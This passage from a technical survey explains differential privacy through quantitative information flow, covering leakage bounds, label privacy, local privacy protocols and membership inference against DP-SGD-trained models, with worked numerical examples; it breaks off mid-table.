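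For 100 people and ε = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Possible values per person | Size of the secret | Largest leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 bits | 54.8 bits |
| 10 | 332 bits | 121 bits |
| 100 | 664 bits | 142 bits |

More than half of the bits in the first row may leak at a value of ε that many people would call strict. The attacker still has almost no hope of guessing the whole database, since the chance can rise only from 2^−100 to 2^−45.2, or about one in 40 trillion. Each person contributes equally to the bound, so doubling the number of people doubles the permitted leakage. Increasing the number of possible values, v, raises each person's share by less and less, and that share always stays below log₂ e^ε, which is 1.44 bits at ε = 1.

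### Queries with few possible answers

A channel that leaks 54.8 bits about 100 people needs answers about as detailed as the database itself. Most queries have far fewer possible answers, and the leakage cannot exceed the logarithm of their number, whatever the noise. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues derive a bound that takes both limits into account. When there are exactly v possible answers, it becomes

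leakage ≤ log₂ [ v e^(uε) / (v − 1 + e^(uε)) ].

The exponent is uε because two databases can differ in all u people. With v = 2, two possible answers, 100 people and ε = 1, the bound is 1 bit to more than forty decimal places, compared with 54.8 bits when the owner may choose any set of answers. Two possible answers can never leak more than 1 bit, so the formula improves on counting the answers only when uε is small. For two people and ε = 1, the bound is 0.82 bits.

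A noisy count of 100 people lies between these extremes. It has 101 possible answers, which limits the leakage to 6.66 bits even without noise. With geometric noise at ε = 1, the column maxima add up to 47.2, so the largest leakage is 5.56 bits, about a tenth of what the general bound permits. The general bound covers every query that satisfies differential privacy at a given ε, and a particular query may leak far less.

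### One person's value when the rest is known

Differential privacy aims to protect each person, more than the database as a whole. To measure the leakage about Alice alone, Alvim, Andrés and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows everyone else's value. The table then has only v rows, one for each value that Alice could have, and all of these databases are neighbours. No entry in a column is more than e^ε times any other entry in it. The column maxima therefore add up to at most e^ε times the sum of any one row, which is 1:

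leakage about one person ≤ log₂ e^ε = ε · log₂ e.

At ε = 1 this is 1.44 bits. If Alice's value has only two possibilities, the bound is useless, because such a secret cannot leak more than 1 bit. The bound for the whole database, with u = 1, is tighter:

leakage about one person ≤ log₂ [ v e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) ].

The companion paper *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011) gives this version of the bound, which doesn't depend on the size of the database. For v = 2 and ε = 1, the bound is 0.55 bits, so an attacker who starts with even odds guesses Alice's value correctly at most 73% of the time.

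How well a given ε protects a record depends heavily on how many values the record could take. At ε = 8, an attacker with even odds between two values could be right 99.97% of the time, so the guarantee gives almost no protection. If Alice's record is instead a long text that the attacker initially has a one in a billion chance of guessing, the same ε limits that chance to about three in a million, because it can grow by a factor of at most e^8, or about 3,000.

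Leakage is an average over outputs, while differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee that applies to each output separately. *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding* (Alvim, 2011) proves that when all the possible databases are neighbours, ε-differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on how much an output can change an attacker's beliefs. For every prior and every output, the probability of each value after seeing the output is within a factor of e^ε of its probability before. At ε = 1, a diagnosis that the attacker considered 10% likely must stay between 3.7% and 27%. This limit applies to Alice's value when the attacker knows everyone else's, but not to the database as a whole, because databases that differ in many people's records are not neighbours.

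The one-person formula also limits how useful a private answer can be. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues consider a query for which of six cities gave a candidate the most votes. A single vote could change the answer from any city to any other, so all six answers count as neighbours, just as Alice's v possible values did. If the cities are equally likely and ε = ln 2, even the best private method lets a user name the right city only 2/7 of the time (28.6%), compared with 16.7% without the query. Geometric noise lowers this to 22.4%, because it is applied as if the cities were in a line and much of it falls on the ends. The user's success rate is the posterior vulnerability of the true answer, the same quantity that measures an attacker's success. The owner wants the reported answer to leak a lot about the true result but little about any one voter.

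### Low leakage without differential privacy

Suppose that an output has probability 10^−6 under one dataset and 0 under its neighbour, and that both datasets otherwise produce the same ordinary output. The column maxima, 10^−6 and 1, sum to 1.000001, so the leakage is at most log₂ 1.000001, or about 0.0000014 bits. Yet no finite ε satisfies differential privacy, because the rare output is impossible under the second dataset. An attacker who sees it knows which of the two datasets the owner used. Making the output even rarer brings the leakage arbitrarily close to zero, while ε remains infinite. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues conclude that no bound on leakage can imply differential privacy. Pointwise maximal leakage, which scores each output separately, does reflect such an output.

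In *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010), Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues had already found two other ways the implication can fail. One is a skewed prior, which can keep the leakage low, as it did for the cancer test. Taking the maximum over all priors removes this problem.

The other counterexample still holds when leakage is maximized over all priors. In an extreme version, there are 100 possible secrets and 100 possible answers, one for each secret. The channel never returns the answer that belongs to the true secret, and returns each of the other 99 with equal probability. An attacker who sees an answer can therefore rule out only one secret. The column maxima add up to 100/99, so the leakage is at most 0.0145 bits, but ε is infinite because every column contains a zero.

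Alvim and colleagues thought this seemed "quite harmless" and suggested that limiting min-capacity might suffice as a notion of privacy in some settings. That judgement is reasonable for a single answer. But if the attacker can repeat the query with fresh noise, each answer may rule out another secret, and only the true one remains after about 500 answers on average. Leakage accounts for this, since 500 answers at 0.0145 bits each allow up to 7.25 bits of leakage, more than the 6.64 bits needed to identify one secret in a hundred.

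A rare output that rules out one of the two possible datasets proves that the other was used. An attacker lucky enough to see that output needs only one query. A one-in-a-million disclosure barely changes a measure that averages over outputs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the disclosure would affect the person and how many people face the same risk.

### Two neighbouring datasets

For a single pair of neighbouring datasets, leakage and differential privacy can be matched exactly. Let p_y and q_y be the probabilities of output y under the two datasets. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, so the Bayes capacity is

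Σ_y max(p_y, q_y) = Σ_y (p_y + q_y + |p_y − q_y|) / 2 = 1 + ½ Σ_y |p_y − q_y|.

The last term is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The difference is largest for the event made up of all outputs that are more likely under one dataset than under the other. *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (Ünsal and Önen, 2022) describes how Barthe and Köpf use the same split to merge the outputs into two groups and show that the merged channel has the same maximum leakage as the original.

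With ε = 0, differential privacy requires that the probability of any event differ by at most δ between neighbouring datasets, or equivalently that their total variation distance be at most δ. Limiting the Bayes capacity to at most 1 + δ for every pair of neighbouring datasets is therefore the same as (0, δ)-differential privacy. The membership test with capacity 1.5 has a total variation distance of 0.5, and the example above with the rare output has a distance of 10^−6.

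The two methods again give equal results. When the true count changes from 2 to 1 or from 1 to 0, the column maxima add up to 4/3 with either method, so both satisfy (0, 1/3)-differential privacy and leak at most 0.42 bits about one person whose neighbour's value the attacker knows. They differ only when ε is allowed to be positive. With ε = ln 2, geometric noise satisfies the definition with δ = 0, but uniform noise still requires δ = 1/3 however large ε is. This is because the answer 3 has probability 1/3 for a count of 2 and probability 0 for a count of 1.

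Any guarantee with a positive ε can be converted into one with ε = 0. From a rule that Ünsal and Önen list, (ε, δ)-differential privacy implies (0, δ′)-differential privacy with

δ′ = 1 − 2(1 − δ) / (1 + e^ε).

For ε = 1 and δ = 0, this gives δ′ = 0.462 and a capacity of 1.462, which is again 0.55 bits. The conversion matters for trained models because the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD does not satisfy pure differential privacy, so the bounds of Alvim, Andrés and colleagues do not apply to it directly. A typical small δ hardly changes the capacity for two neighbouring datasets. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, it changes only in the sixth decimal place.

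Converting in this direction loses information, and (0, δ)-differential privacy is a poor target for a training algorithm. With N records, replacing them all, one at a time, can change the probability of any event by at most Nδ. If δ is far below 1/N, the model is almost the same whatever the records contain, so it has learned almost nothing from them. If δ is 1/N, an algorithm can publish one record picked at random and still satisfy the definition. With 1,000 records, that algorithm has a capacity of 1.001 for each pair of neighbours and leaks about 0.0014 bits, but it always exposes somebody. A positive ε avoids this problem because the factors of e^ε multiply as more records change, so the model can depend heavily on the records as a group while δ stays far below 1/N.

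### The whole training set or one record

A trained model is a very detailed answer to a query about its training set, and the meaning of its leakage depends on the choice of secret. If the secret is the whole training set, the table has a row for every possible set, and the leakage that differential privacy permits grows with the number of records. For 10,000 records with very many possible values each, pure differential privacy with ε = 1 permits about 14,400 bits. This is far below the limit of 32 million bits that comes from counting the possible outputs of a model with a million 32-bit weights.

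Total leakage does not show how the leakage is divided among people. Suppose a database records whether each of 100 patients has a disease. A program that prints only the first patient's diagnosis leaks exactly 1 bit about the database, but it exposes that patient completely. Randomised response with ε = 1 has a much higher total leakage, 54.8 bits, but leaks at most 0.55 bits about any one patient.

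Some leakage about the whole set is also the purpose of training. Alvim notes that a query answer that revealed nothing about the database would be useless. A hospital wants its model to reveal that a certain pattern on a scan often means pneumonia, which is a fact about the records as a group, but not that one particular patient had pneumonia. When the secret is one record and the others are known, the leakage measures only what the model reveals about that one patient.

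If the records are independent, an attacker who knows all the records except Alice's is the worst case. For an attacker who does not know the others, the rows then average over them and still differ by at most a factor of e^ε, so the bound holds. If the records are correlated, as they are within a family, an attacker who does not know the relatives' records can learn more about Alice from the output than the one-person bound allows.

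The developer must also decide which values a record could have had. Alvim gives the example of a small company in which every employee earns the same salary s and may choose whether to take part in a survey of the average salary. If the developer considers only databases in which each person either earns s or is absent, the average is always s, and publishing it without noise satisfies differential privacy for every ε. The published average doesn't reveal who took part, but it does reveal every employee's salary, including the salaries of those who stayed out. To protect the salaries, the developer must also include databases in which an employee earns some other amount, and add enough noise to make the possible salaries hard to tell apart.

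The meaning of ε also depends on the definition of neighbours. In their 2010 report, Alvim and colleagues counted two databases as neighbours only if one had an extra record. Changing a record then takes two steps, removing the old version and adding the new one, so the probabilities can differ by a factor of e^(2ε). Their bound for one record is therefore 2ε · log₂ e, twice the later bound. Under that definition, a model with ε = 1 may leak up to 0.82 bits about a two-valued field instead of 0.55, and an attacker who starts with even odds could guess the field correctly 88% of the time instead of 73%.

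## Training labels randomised before the model sees them

A developer can also add noise to the records before training begins. Suppose the hospital that sorts scans into ten diagnoses wants to hide only the diagnosis recorded with each scan, because some attackers may already have the scan. The diagnosis is the record's *label*, and the scan supplies its *features*. *Label differential privacy* applies the usual definition to datasets that differ in the label of one record, and gives the features no protection. *BlockRR* (2026) credits Chaudhuri and Hsu with introducing it in 2011. Similarly, an advertising company knows which ad it showed, and the secret is whether the user clicked.

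The oldest method is randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with sensitive questions. Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, apply it to training labels. With k possible labels, the program keeps the true label with probability p and replaces it with each of the others with probability q:

p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1), q = 1 / (e^ε + k − 1).

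The channel has p on the diagonal and q everywhere else. The largest entry in every column is p, so the Bayes capacity is

k p = k e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1).

This equals the one-person limit from the previous section, so no other way of randomising a label at the same ε can leak more. For k = 10 and ε = 1, the program keeps the true label with probability 23.2% and outputs each wrong label with probability 8.5%. The capacity is 2.32, or 1.21 bits. An attacker who starts with ten equally likely labels improves their chance of guessing the right one from 10% to 23%.

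A model can learn from such labels even though more than three quarters of them are wrong, because the right diagnosis is still the most common label among many similar scans. In *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained models this way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on new images was 93.3% at ε = 1 and 20.8% at ε = 0.1.

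### From the noisy label to the deployed model

After the program has drawn a patient's noisy label, training uses that label, the features, the other records and some random choices, but never the true label. If the other records stay the same, the patient's true label can affect the trained model only through the noisy one. The model and every answer it gives are then post-processing of the noisy label, so the answers cannot leak more than the 1.21 bits that the noisy label itself could leak.

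Training itself needs no noise, and the hospital may publish the weights and even the training seed, as long as it keeps secret the random choices that altered the labels. It must not draw new noisy labels for each pass through the data. With a hundred independent draws at ε = 1, the guarantee would weaken to ε = 100. Ghazi and colleagues draw each noisy label once and reuse it throughout training.

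The argument also requires that the attacker already know how scans relate to diagnoses in general. Someone who cannot read digits could run the MNIST model on its own training images and, according to Wu and colleagues, get 93.3% of the labels right. Guessing would get 10% right, so this is a ninefold improvement, although the channel for one label allows only a factor of 2.32. The extra information comes from the other records. Their labels are evidence about this one as long as the attacker doesn't know the general pattern, because the same pattern produced them all.

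No value of ε above zero can prevent the true labels from being recovered. Wu and colleagues prove this with a dataset of two kinds of record, where the kind determines the label. At ε = 0.1, randomised response keeps a two-valued label 52.5% of the time. With 10,000 records of each kind, a majority vote over the noisy labels is almost certain to find the right label for each kind, and therefore for every record. But the vote would work equally well for someone whose record was not in the data. The MNIST model was also exactly as accurate on new images as on its training images.

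Wu and colleagues therefore compare the attacker with someone who knows the features and how labels generally depend on them, but has not seen the model. If each label is independent of the other records given its own features, ε-label differential privacy limits the attacker's advantage in accuracy to the value δ′ from the previous section, or 46 percentage points at ε = 1. This bound holds for every method with that ε, and a particular method may have a tighter one. For randomised response with ten labels, changing the true label changes the probability of any event by at most p − q, which limits the advantage to 15 points at the same ε.

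The comparison assumes that the attacker has the features. Label differential privacy does not protect the features, so an attacker who lacks them may recover them from the model and then use them to guess the label. Ordinary differential privacy covers the whole record, so it limits this attack as well.

### When the features already suggest the label

The increase from 10% to 23% assumes that all ten diagnoses are equally likely, but an attacker who has the scan seldom starts there. Suppose the scan suggests pneumonia with probability 0.9 and tuberculosis with probability 0.1. The attacker then sees the noisy label:

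| Noisy label | How often it occurs | Pneumonia afterwards | Tuberculosis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 21.7% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Tuberculosis | 10.0% | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| One of the other eight | 68.3% | 90.0% | 10.0% |

Pneumonia remains the best guess in every row. The attacker is right 90% of the time with or without the noisy label, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. To change the best guess, the noisy label would have to outweigh prior odds of nine to one, but it can shift the odds by a factor of at most e^ε = 2.72. For this attacker, the leakage is above zero only when ε exceeds ln 9, about 2.2.

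The capacity of 2.32 overstates this attacker's gain in accuracy, while the leakage of zero does not reflect the change in the attacker's beliefs. A noisy label of "tuberculosis" raises the probability that the person has the disease from 10% to 23%. An employer who wants to avoid hiring anyone with tuberculosis might act on the higher probability but not on the lower one.

Ghazi and colleagues use such priors to make the noisy labels more accurate. Their method applies randomised response to only the j most likely labels for a record, and picks one of them at random if the true label is not among them. It chooses j to maximise the chance that the reported label is correct. For the scan above, that chance is 90% with j = 1, 73% with j = 2 and 23% with j = 10. The method therefore uses j = 1 and reports "pneumonia" whatever the true diagnosis is, which leaks nothing about the diagnosis. Ghazi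 and colleagues prove that no ε-differentially private method reports the correct label more often under the given prior.

However, a reported label that is usually correct may teach the model nothing if it doesn't depend on the true label. Wu and colleagues tried the method on a million records of ad clicks published by the company Criteo, in which about 97% of people did not click. With that prior and ε = 2, always reporting "no click" is right 97% of the time, compared with at most 88% for randomised response on both labels. The method therefore reported "no click" for every training record, so the model could learn nothing from the labels.

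Other methods did little better on these data at low ε. At ε of 2 or less, every private model predicted clicks worse than a constant estimate. Attackers using these models named about 97% of the labels correctly by guessing "no click" nearly every time. Wu and colleagues also scored the attacks with more weight on clicks, so that this strategy scored only 0.5. On that measure, attacks at ε ≤ 2 scored below 0.676, the score they estimated an attacker could reach from the features alone. This is weak evidence that the methods protect labels, because the models had learned so little about clicks.

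*Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) distinguishes tasks where the features determine the label, such as recognising digits, from tasks where the label remains uncertain, such as predicting clicks. Label privacy matters mainly for the second kind. To test label privacy on ordinary images, the researchers added deliberately mislabelled records, called *canaries*, whose labels an attacker cannot work out from the picture.

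### What ε measures

If people randomise their own values before sending them to anyone, the guarantee is called *local differential privacy*. Any two values then count as neighbours, so ε limits the ratio between any two entries in a column. Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi (2022), in *Explaining ε in local differential privacy*, compare two ways of randomising a survey answer, one of which is the geometric noise from the previous section:

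| True answer | Geometric noise: yes, maybe, no | Randomised response: yes, maybe, no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| Maybe | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 |
| No | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/5, 1/5, 3/5 |

The largest ratio within a column is now 4 for geometric noise, because "yes" and "no" also count as neighbours, and 3 for randomised response, so randomised response is safer as measured by ε. Geometric noise is safer as measured by Bayes capacity, because its column maxima add up to 1.67, compared with 1.80 for randomised response. The rankings differ because ε depends on the smallest entry in a column as well as the largest. Geometric noise seldom turns "no" into "yes", so a "yes" is strong evidence against "no". But it reveals little about people whose true answer is "maybe", which lowers the sum of its column maxima.

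Averaging over outputs is only part of the explanation. For an attacker who starts with three equally likely answers, even the most revealing output multiplies the chance of a right guess by 1.71 with geometric noise and 1.80 with randomised response. The ranking by ε appears only under more lopsided priors. If the attacker is 99% sure of "no" and gives "yes" the other 1%, a reported "yes" raises that 1% to 3.9% with geometric noise and to 2.9% with randomised response. As the initial probability of "yes" shrinks, the factor by which the report multiplies it approaches 4 with geometric noise and 3 with randomised response.

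Fernandes and colleagues turn this into a general statement about ε. For a gain function g, they define *max-case leakage* as the attacker's expected gain after the most favourable output, divided by the expected gain beforehand. Its largest value over all priors and all non-negative gain functions, the *max-case capacity*, is exactly e^ε for the smallest ε that the channel satisfies. The upper bound takes two steps. Seeing output y can multiply the expected gain by at most

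max_x C_xy / Pr(y),

and Pr(y), being an average of the entries in the column, is never smaller than the smallest of them. The ratio is therefore at most the largest entry divided by the smallest, which is at most e^ε. A prior that puts almost all its weight on the secret with the smallest entry comes as close to this limit as desired.

In the tuberculosis example, the largest such factor was 2.32. If the probability of tuberculosis given the scan had been one in a thousand, a noisy label of "tuberculosis" would have multiplied it by 2.71, close to the limit of 2.72. The Bayes capacity, which caps only the average gain, cannot exceed e^ε. A person worried about an unlucky output should look at ε, and an organisation that expects attackers to guess everyone's value should also calculate the capacity.

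### Seven protocols with the same ε

Companies use local differential privacy to count how often certain values occur among their users, such as which websites they visit. Gonze and colleagues write seven protocols for this task as channels. For ten equally likely values and ε = 1, the channels give these results, where the attacker's success in reconstructing a user's value is again the capacity divided by k:

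| Protocol | What the user sends | Bayes capacity | Reconstruction success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | One value | 2.32 | 23.2% |
| Optimised local hashing | A random grouping of the values into 4 groups, and a randomised group number | 1.83 | 18.3% |
| Optimised unary encoding | Ten bits, one per value, with 1s altered more often than 0s | 1.81 | 18.1% |
| Subset selection | A set of 3 values that is more likely than chance to include the true one | 1.79 | 17.9% |
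| Symmetric unary encoding | Ten bits, each flipped with the same probability | 1.64 | 16.4% |
| Thresholding | Ten bits, made by adding noise to each and comparing it with a threshold of 0.75 | 1.61 | 16.1% |
| Binary local hashing | A random grouping into 2 groups, and a randomised group number | 1.46 | 14.6% |

The value for subset selection comes from adding up the column maxima. The formula in the paper counts only k outputs instead of all 120 subsets, so it would give a capacity of 0.15, which is impossible because capacity is never below 1.

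Gonze and colleagues themselves corrected an earlier formula for local hashing. It put the success rate at

e^ε / [ (e^ε + g − 1) · max(k/g, 1) ],

where g is the number of groups. With two values, two groups and ε = 1, this gives 73.1%. But a random grouping puts both values in the same group half the time, and the report then reveals nothing. The attacker is right 50% of the time in those cases and 73.1% in the rest, or 61.6% overall. The earlier derivation had used the average number of values in the reported group, when it should have averaged the chance of picking the right one. The corrected formula is

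[ e^ε g^k − (e^ε − 1)(g − 1)^k ] / [ (e^ε + g − 1) k g^(k−1) ].

In simulations with 1,000 users, repeated 1,000 times, the new formula matched the measured success rate for every k at ε = 3 and ε = 5. The old formula was accurate only when k was large.

### When one protocol is safer against every attacker

The order in the table holds for an attacker with a uniform prior who wants the exact value. *Refinement* is a stronger comparison. Channel B refines channel A if A · W = B for some post-processing W. B then leaks no more than A to any attacker with any prior. Conversely, if B leaks no more than A under every gain function, such a W exists. *The Laplace Mechanism has optimal utility for differential privacy over continuous queries* (2021) lists this among several equivalent definitions.

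Neither survey method refines the other, because post-processing cannot raise ε or the Bayes capacity. Geometric noise has the larger ε, so post-processing randomised response cannot produce it. Randomised response has the larger capacity, so it cannot be produced by post-processing geometric noise. In general, if one channel has the larger ε and the other has the larger capacity, neither refines the other.

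When there are only two secrets, such as membership and non-membership, a graph shows whether one channel refines another. An attacker who tests for membership has a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β. The *trade-off function* gives the lowest possible β for each α, and *f-differential privacy* requires this curve to stay at or above a chosen function f. *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi, 2025) proves that one two-secret channel refines another exactly when its curve is nowhere lower than the other's. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) traces this equivalence to a 1951 theorem by Blackwell.

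The hospital's membership test from the first section has α = 0.1 and β = 0.4, so its curve runs in straight lines from (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.4) to (1, 0). The steepest slope is 0.6/0.1 = 6, which is e^ε. The smallest value of α + β on the curve is 0.5, so the Bayes capacity is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Each measure therefore depends on one feature of the curve, while refinement compares entire curves.

Fernandes and colleagues show that a two-secret channel satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy exactly when it refines a channel that reveals the secret with probability δ and otherwise applies randomised response. The latter channel leaks the most that the definition allows, and its capacity gives the conversion from (ε, δ) to (0, δ′) in the previous section.

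Gonze and colleagues use these curves to compare the protocols that treat each bit separately. If one protocol's channel for a single bit refines another's, its channel for the full report does too. They find that thresholding refines symmetric unary encoding at every threshold between 0.5 and 1, so it never leaks more than symmetric encoding to anyone. Thresholding also refines optimised unary encoding if the threshold is at least 0.8 for ε = 0.8, or at least about 0.95 for ε = 3. The safer protocol is also no more useful for any purpose, because an honest analyst's success can be measured by a gain function too. A developer who treats ε as the only measure of privacy would therefore have no reason to choose thresholding over symmetric encoding.

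For single bits, neither symmetric nor optimised unary encoding refines the other at any positive ε. This does not prove the same for full reports, but it also holds for them with ten values and ε = 1, where the safer protocol depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker with ten equally likely candidates guesses correctly 18.1% of the time against optimised encoding and 16.4% against symmetric encoding. An attacker who has narrowed the value down to two equally likely candidates guesses correctly 61.6% of the time against optimised encoding and 62.2% against symmetric encoding.

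Gonze and colleagues also tested the three bitwise protocols on 10,000 clicks on the ten most popular items of a Hungarian news site. Symmetric encoding always leaked more than thresholding, as the proof requires. At ε = 8 and ε = 16, thresholding leaked more than optimised encoding when the threshold was too low for refinement. With 50 possible values, the calculated capacities of symmetric and optimised encoding cross at an ε of about 7, so which of the two is safer depends on ε, even for an attacker with a uniform prior.

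Lowering ε makes randomised response and each of the bitwise protocols safer against every attacker, provided that the threshold in thresholding stays the same. Gonze and colleagues found no such result for subset selection or local hashing, but it does hold when the subset size or the number of groups is fixed, because randomly replacing some of the reported sets or group numbers turns the channel for a larger ε into the channel for a smaller one. Subset selection and optimised local hashing change these sizes as ε changes, and whether a smaller ε is still safer against every attacker when they do is an open question.

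## Membership and attribute inference against a classifier trained with noise

A developer can protect whole records, not just their labels, by training with DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient and adds Gaussian noise at every step. The resulting channel is too large to write out, because one output is a sequence of thousands of weight vectors and each row covers every possible choice of batches and noise. *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless gives a short formula for how well an attacker can guess membership or an unknown attribute from the channel's output.

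### Advantage and Bayes security

The usual score for membership attacks, *advantage*, comes from cryptography. *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of a 2018 conference paper, defines it for trained models through an experiment. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a random record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population, and the attacker guesses which it is. The advantage is the *true positive rate* (the share of members the attacker calls members) minus the *false positive rate* (the share of non-members the attacker calls members). The membership test from the first section, which returns "member" for 60% of members and 10% of non-members, has an advantage of 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

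Cherubin and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who knows every other training record and sees the weights after each step. In their membership game, the developer draws one record from a list of candidates according to a prior and adds it to the training set, and the attacker has to name it. In their attribute game, the attacker knows all of the target record except one field and has to name that field's value. Either game can have more than two possible answers and an uneven prior, so a difference between two rates no longer works. They use a normalised advantage instead:

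Adv(π) = [V(π, C) − V(π)] / [1 − V(π)].

Adv(π) is the share of the attacker's initial error that the output removes under the prior π. *Bayes security*, β*, is one minus the largest value of Adv(π) over all priors. A β* of 1 means the output leaks nothing. Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2020) developed the theory of this measure in *Bayes Security*.

For two secrets, the worst prior is an even one. V(π) is then 1/2 and V(π, C) is half the sum of the column maxima, which gives

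β* = 2 − Bayes capacity = 1 − total variation distance.

The membership test has a capacity of 1.5, so β* = 0.5. If β* were 0.9, the capacity would be 1.1, or 0.14 bits, and an attacker who starts with even odds would be right at most 55% of the time.

The link to differential privacy follows from results in the section on noisy queries. If δ is the smallest value for which (0, δ)-differential privacy holds, then β* = 1 − δ. A guarantee with a positive ε implies

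β* ≥ 2(1 − δ) / (1 + e^ε).

For pure differential privacy, Yeom and colleagues showed that the advantage is at most e^ε − 1. That bound is useless once ε exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the advantage can never be greater than 1. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues replaced it with (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) and showed that some channels reach this value.

They also proved that if an attacker sees the outputs of two channels that act independently on the same secret, the combined Bayes security β* is at least the product of the two channels' values. Ten models trained on the same records with fresh noise, each with β* = 0.9, could therefore have a combined β* as low as about 0.35.

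### Why two equally likely secrets are the worst case

The Bayes capacity describes an attacker for whom all secrets are equally likely. With more than two secrets, the worst case for normalised advantage is instead a prior that gives probability 1/2 to each of the two secrets that are easiest to tell apart and zero to the rest.

This follows from writing 1 − Adv(π) as the attacker's error with the output divided by the error without it. The worst prior minimizes this ratio. Every uneven prior is a mixture of even priors over smaller groups of secrets. For example, the prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) results from using an even prior over all three secrets with probability 0.6, an even prior over the first two with probability 0.2, and the first secret alone with probability 0.2. Knowing which even prior applied might help an attacker who sees the output, but it would not help one who doesn't, because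 the best guess would be the first secret in every case. The error without the output therefore equals the average over the even priors, while the error with the output is at least the average. The ratio for the mixture therefore cannot be lower than the lowest ratio among the even priors.

Whatever the size of the group, at least one pair of its secrets has a ratio no higher than the whole group's. For k equally likely secrets, the ratio is found by averaging the k − 1 entries other than the largest in each column of the channel, then summing these averages over the columns. For a pair of secrets, it is the sum of the smaller of the two entries in each column. Averaging the ratio over all pairs in the group therefore gives a weighted average of the same k − 1 entries in each column, with the smallest counted k − 1 times and the second-largest once. Because smaller entries get more weight,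 this average cannot exceed the group's ratio.

A designer who wants the Bayes security of a system therefore needs to consider only pairs of secrets. However, β* is zero whenever two secrets can never produce the same output. Every deterministic program whose output depends on its secret has β* = 0, including both of Smith's, although one of them reveals the whole secret far more often than the other. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues therefore recommend the Bayes capacity for deterministic programs with many nearly equally likely secrets, and Bayes security when the attacker has already narrowed the secret down to a few.

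### From noisy gradients to one formula

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient to length at most R, adds noise of standard deviation σR, and runs for T steps, with each record entering a given batch with probability p. Because of the result above, Cherubin and colleagues need to compare only two equally likely target records.

The attacker knows the other records and sees the weights, and so can work out what those records contributed to each step. Cherubin and colleagues give the attacker the remainder of each step directly. With probability p, this is the target's clipped gradient plus noise, and otherwise it is noise alone. Given the other records, the weights are post-processing of these remainders, so they cannot leak more than the remainders do.

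Over T steps, there are 2^T possible patterns of batches that did or did not include the target. Each pattern produces a Gaussian distribution with its own centre, and the attacker sees a mixture of them all. No exact formula exists for the total variation distance between two such mixtures. Cherubin and colleagues therefore replace each mixture with a single Gaussian, centred at p times the target's gradients. The distance between two Gaussians with the same spread does have a formula. If their centres are a distance d apart, it is

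erf( d / (2√2 σR) ),

where erf is the error function from statistics. Two clipped gradients are at most 2R apart, which happens when they have full length and point in opposite directions. Over T steps, the centres can therefore be at most 2pR√T apart, and the result is

β* ≈ 1 − erf( p√T / (√2 σ) ).

A developer can solve this for the training settings. For instance, p must be about 0.00035σ to limit an attacker who starts with even odds to 51% over 5,000 steps.

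The theorem subtracts an error term of order √(pT)/σ for replacing the mixtures, and this term can be large. The proof bounds the error for each mixture by √(p(1 − p)T) / (2σ), where pT is the number of passes through the data, or *epochs*. In one of the experiments below, σ is 3.51 and the calculation covers 20 epochs, so the bound is about 0.63 for each mixture and 1.27 for both. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for that run, and the evidence for the formula comes from numerical checks.

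Cherubin and colleagues compared the formula with a *privacy accountant*, a program that numerically adds up the privacy loss of all the steps. With p = 0.001 and σ of at least 1, the two values of β* differed by at most 0.01 for up to 50 epochs and by about 0.02 at 100. The error was large for σ below 1, and they advise against using the formula there. Computing the formula takes orders of magnitude less time than running the accountant, which helps most when a developer is searching for good settings. The time saved matters little during training, because DP-SGD itself roughly doubles the running time.

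Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, give a formula that needs no error term. They study a version of DP-SGD that uses each record exactly once per epoch, at a random one of M steps. After E epochs, an attacker who starts with even odds on whether a record was in the training set is right with probability at most

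1/2 + ¼ √[ (1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1 ].

The proof uses the likelihood ratio of the noisy updates with and without the record. The attacker does not know which of the M steps used the record, so the ratio is an average over those steps, and its variance is divided by M. To combine epochs, the proof multiplies their values of one plus the variance. The total variation distance is at most half the square root of the resulting variance.

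With M = 100, E = 10 and σ = 1.737, the formula gives 55%. The exact worst case, which Ertan and van Dijk computed numerically, is 53.9%. Replacing the mixtures with single Gaussians, as Cherubin and colleagues do, would give 53.6% for the same settings. With 128 steps, 125 epochs and σ = 1.561, the approximation would give 62.4%, while the exact value is 63.7%. The errors are small, but both make training look safer than it is.

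### Results for two datasets

Cherubin and colleagues trained small neural networks on two tables of personal data. *Adult* holds 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, and the network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Purchase* holds the shopping histories of 197,324 customers. The unknown attribute was the person's age in Adult and whether the customer had bought a particular item in Purchase. They chose the noise so that β* for membership would be 0.9 after 20 epochs, and then trained for 30. The most accurate models gave these results:

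| Dataset | Attacker's goal | β* | Success with even odds | Most true positives at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Membership | 0.88 | 56% | 22% |
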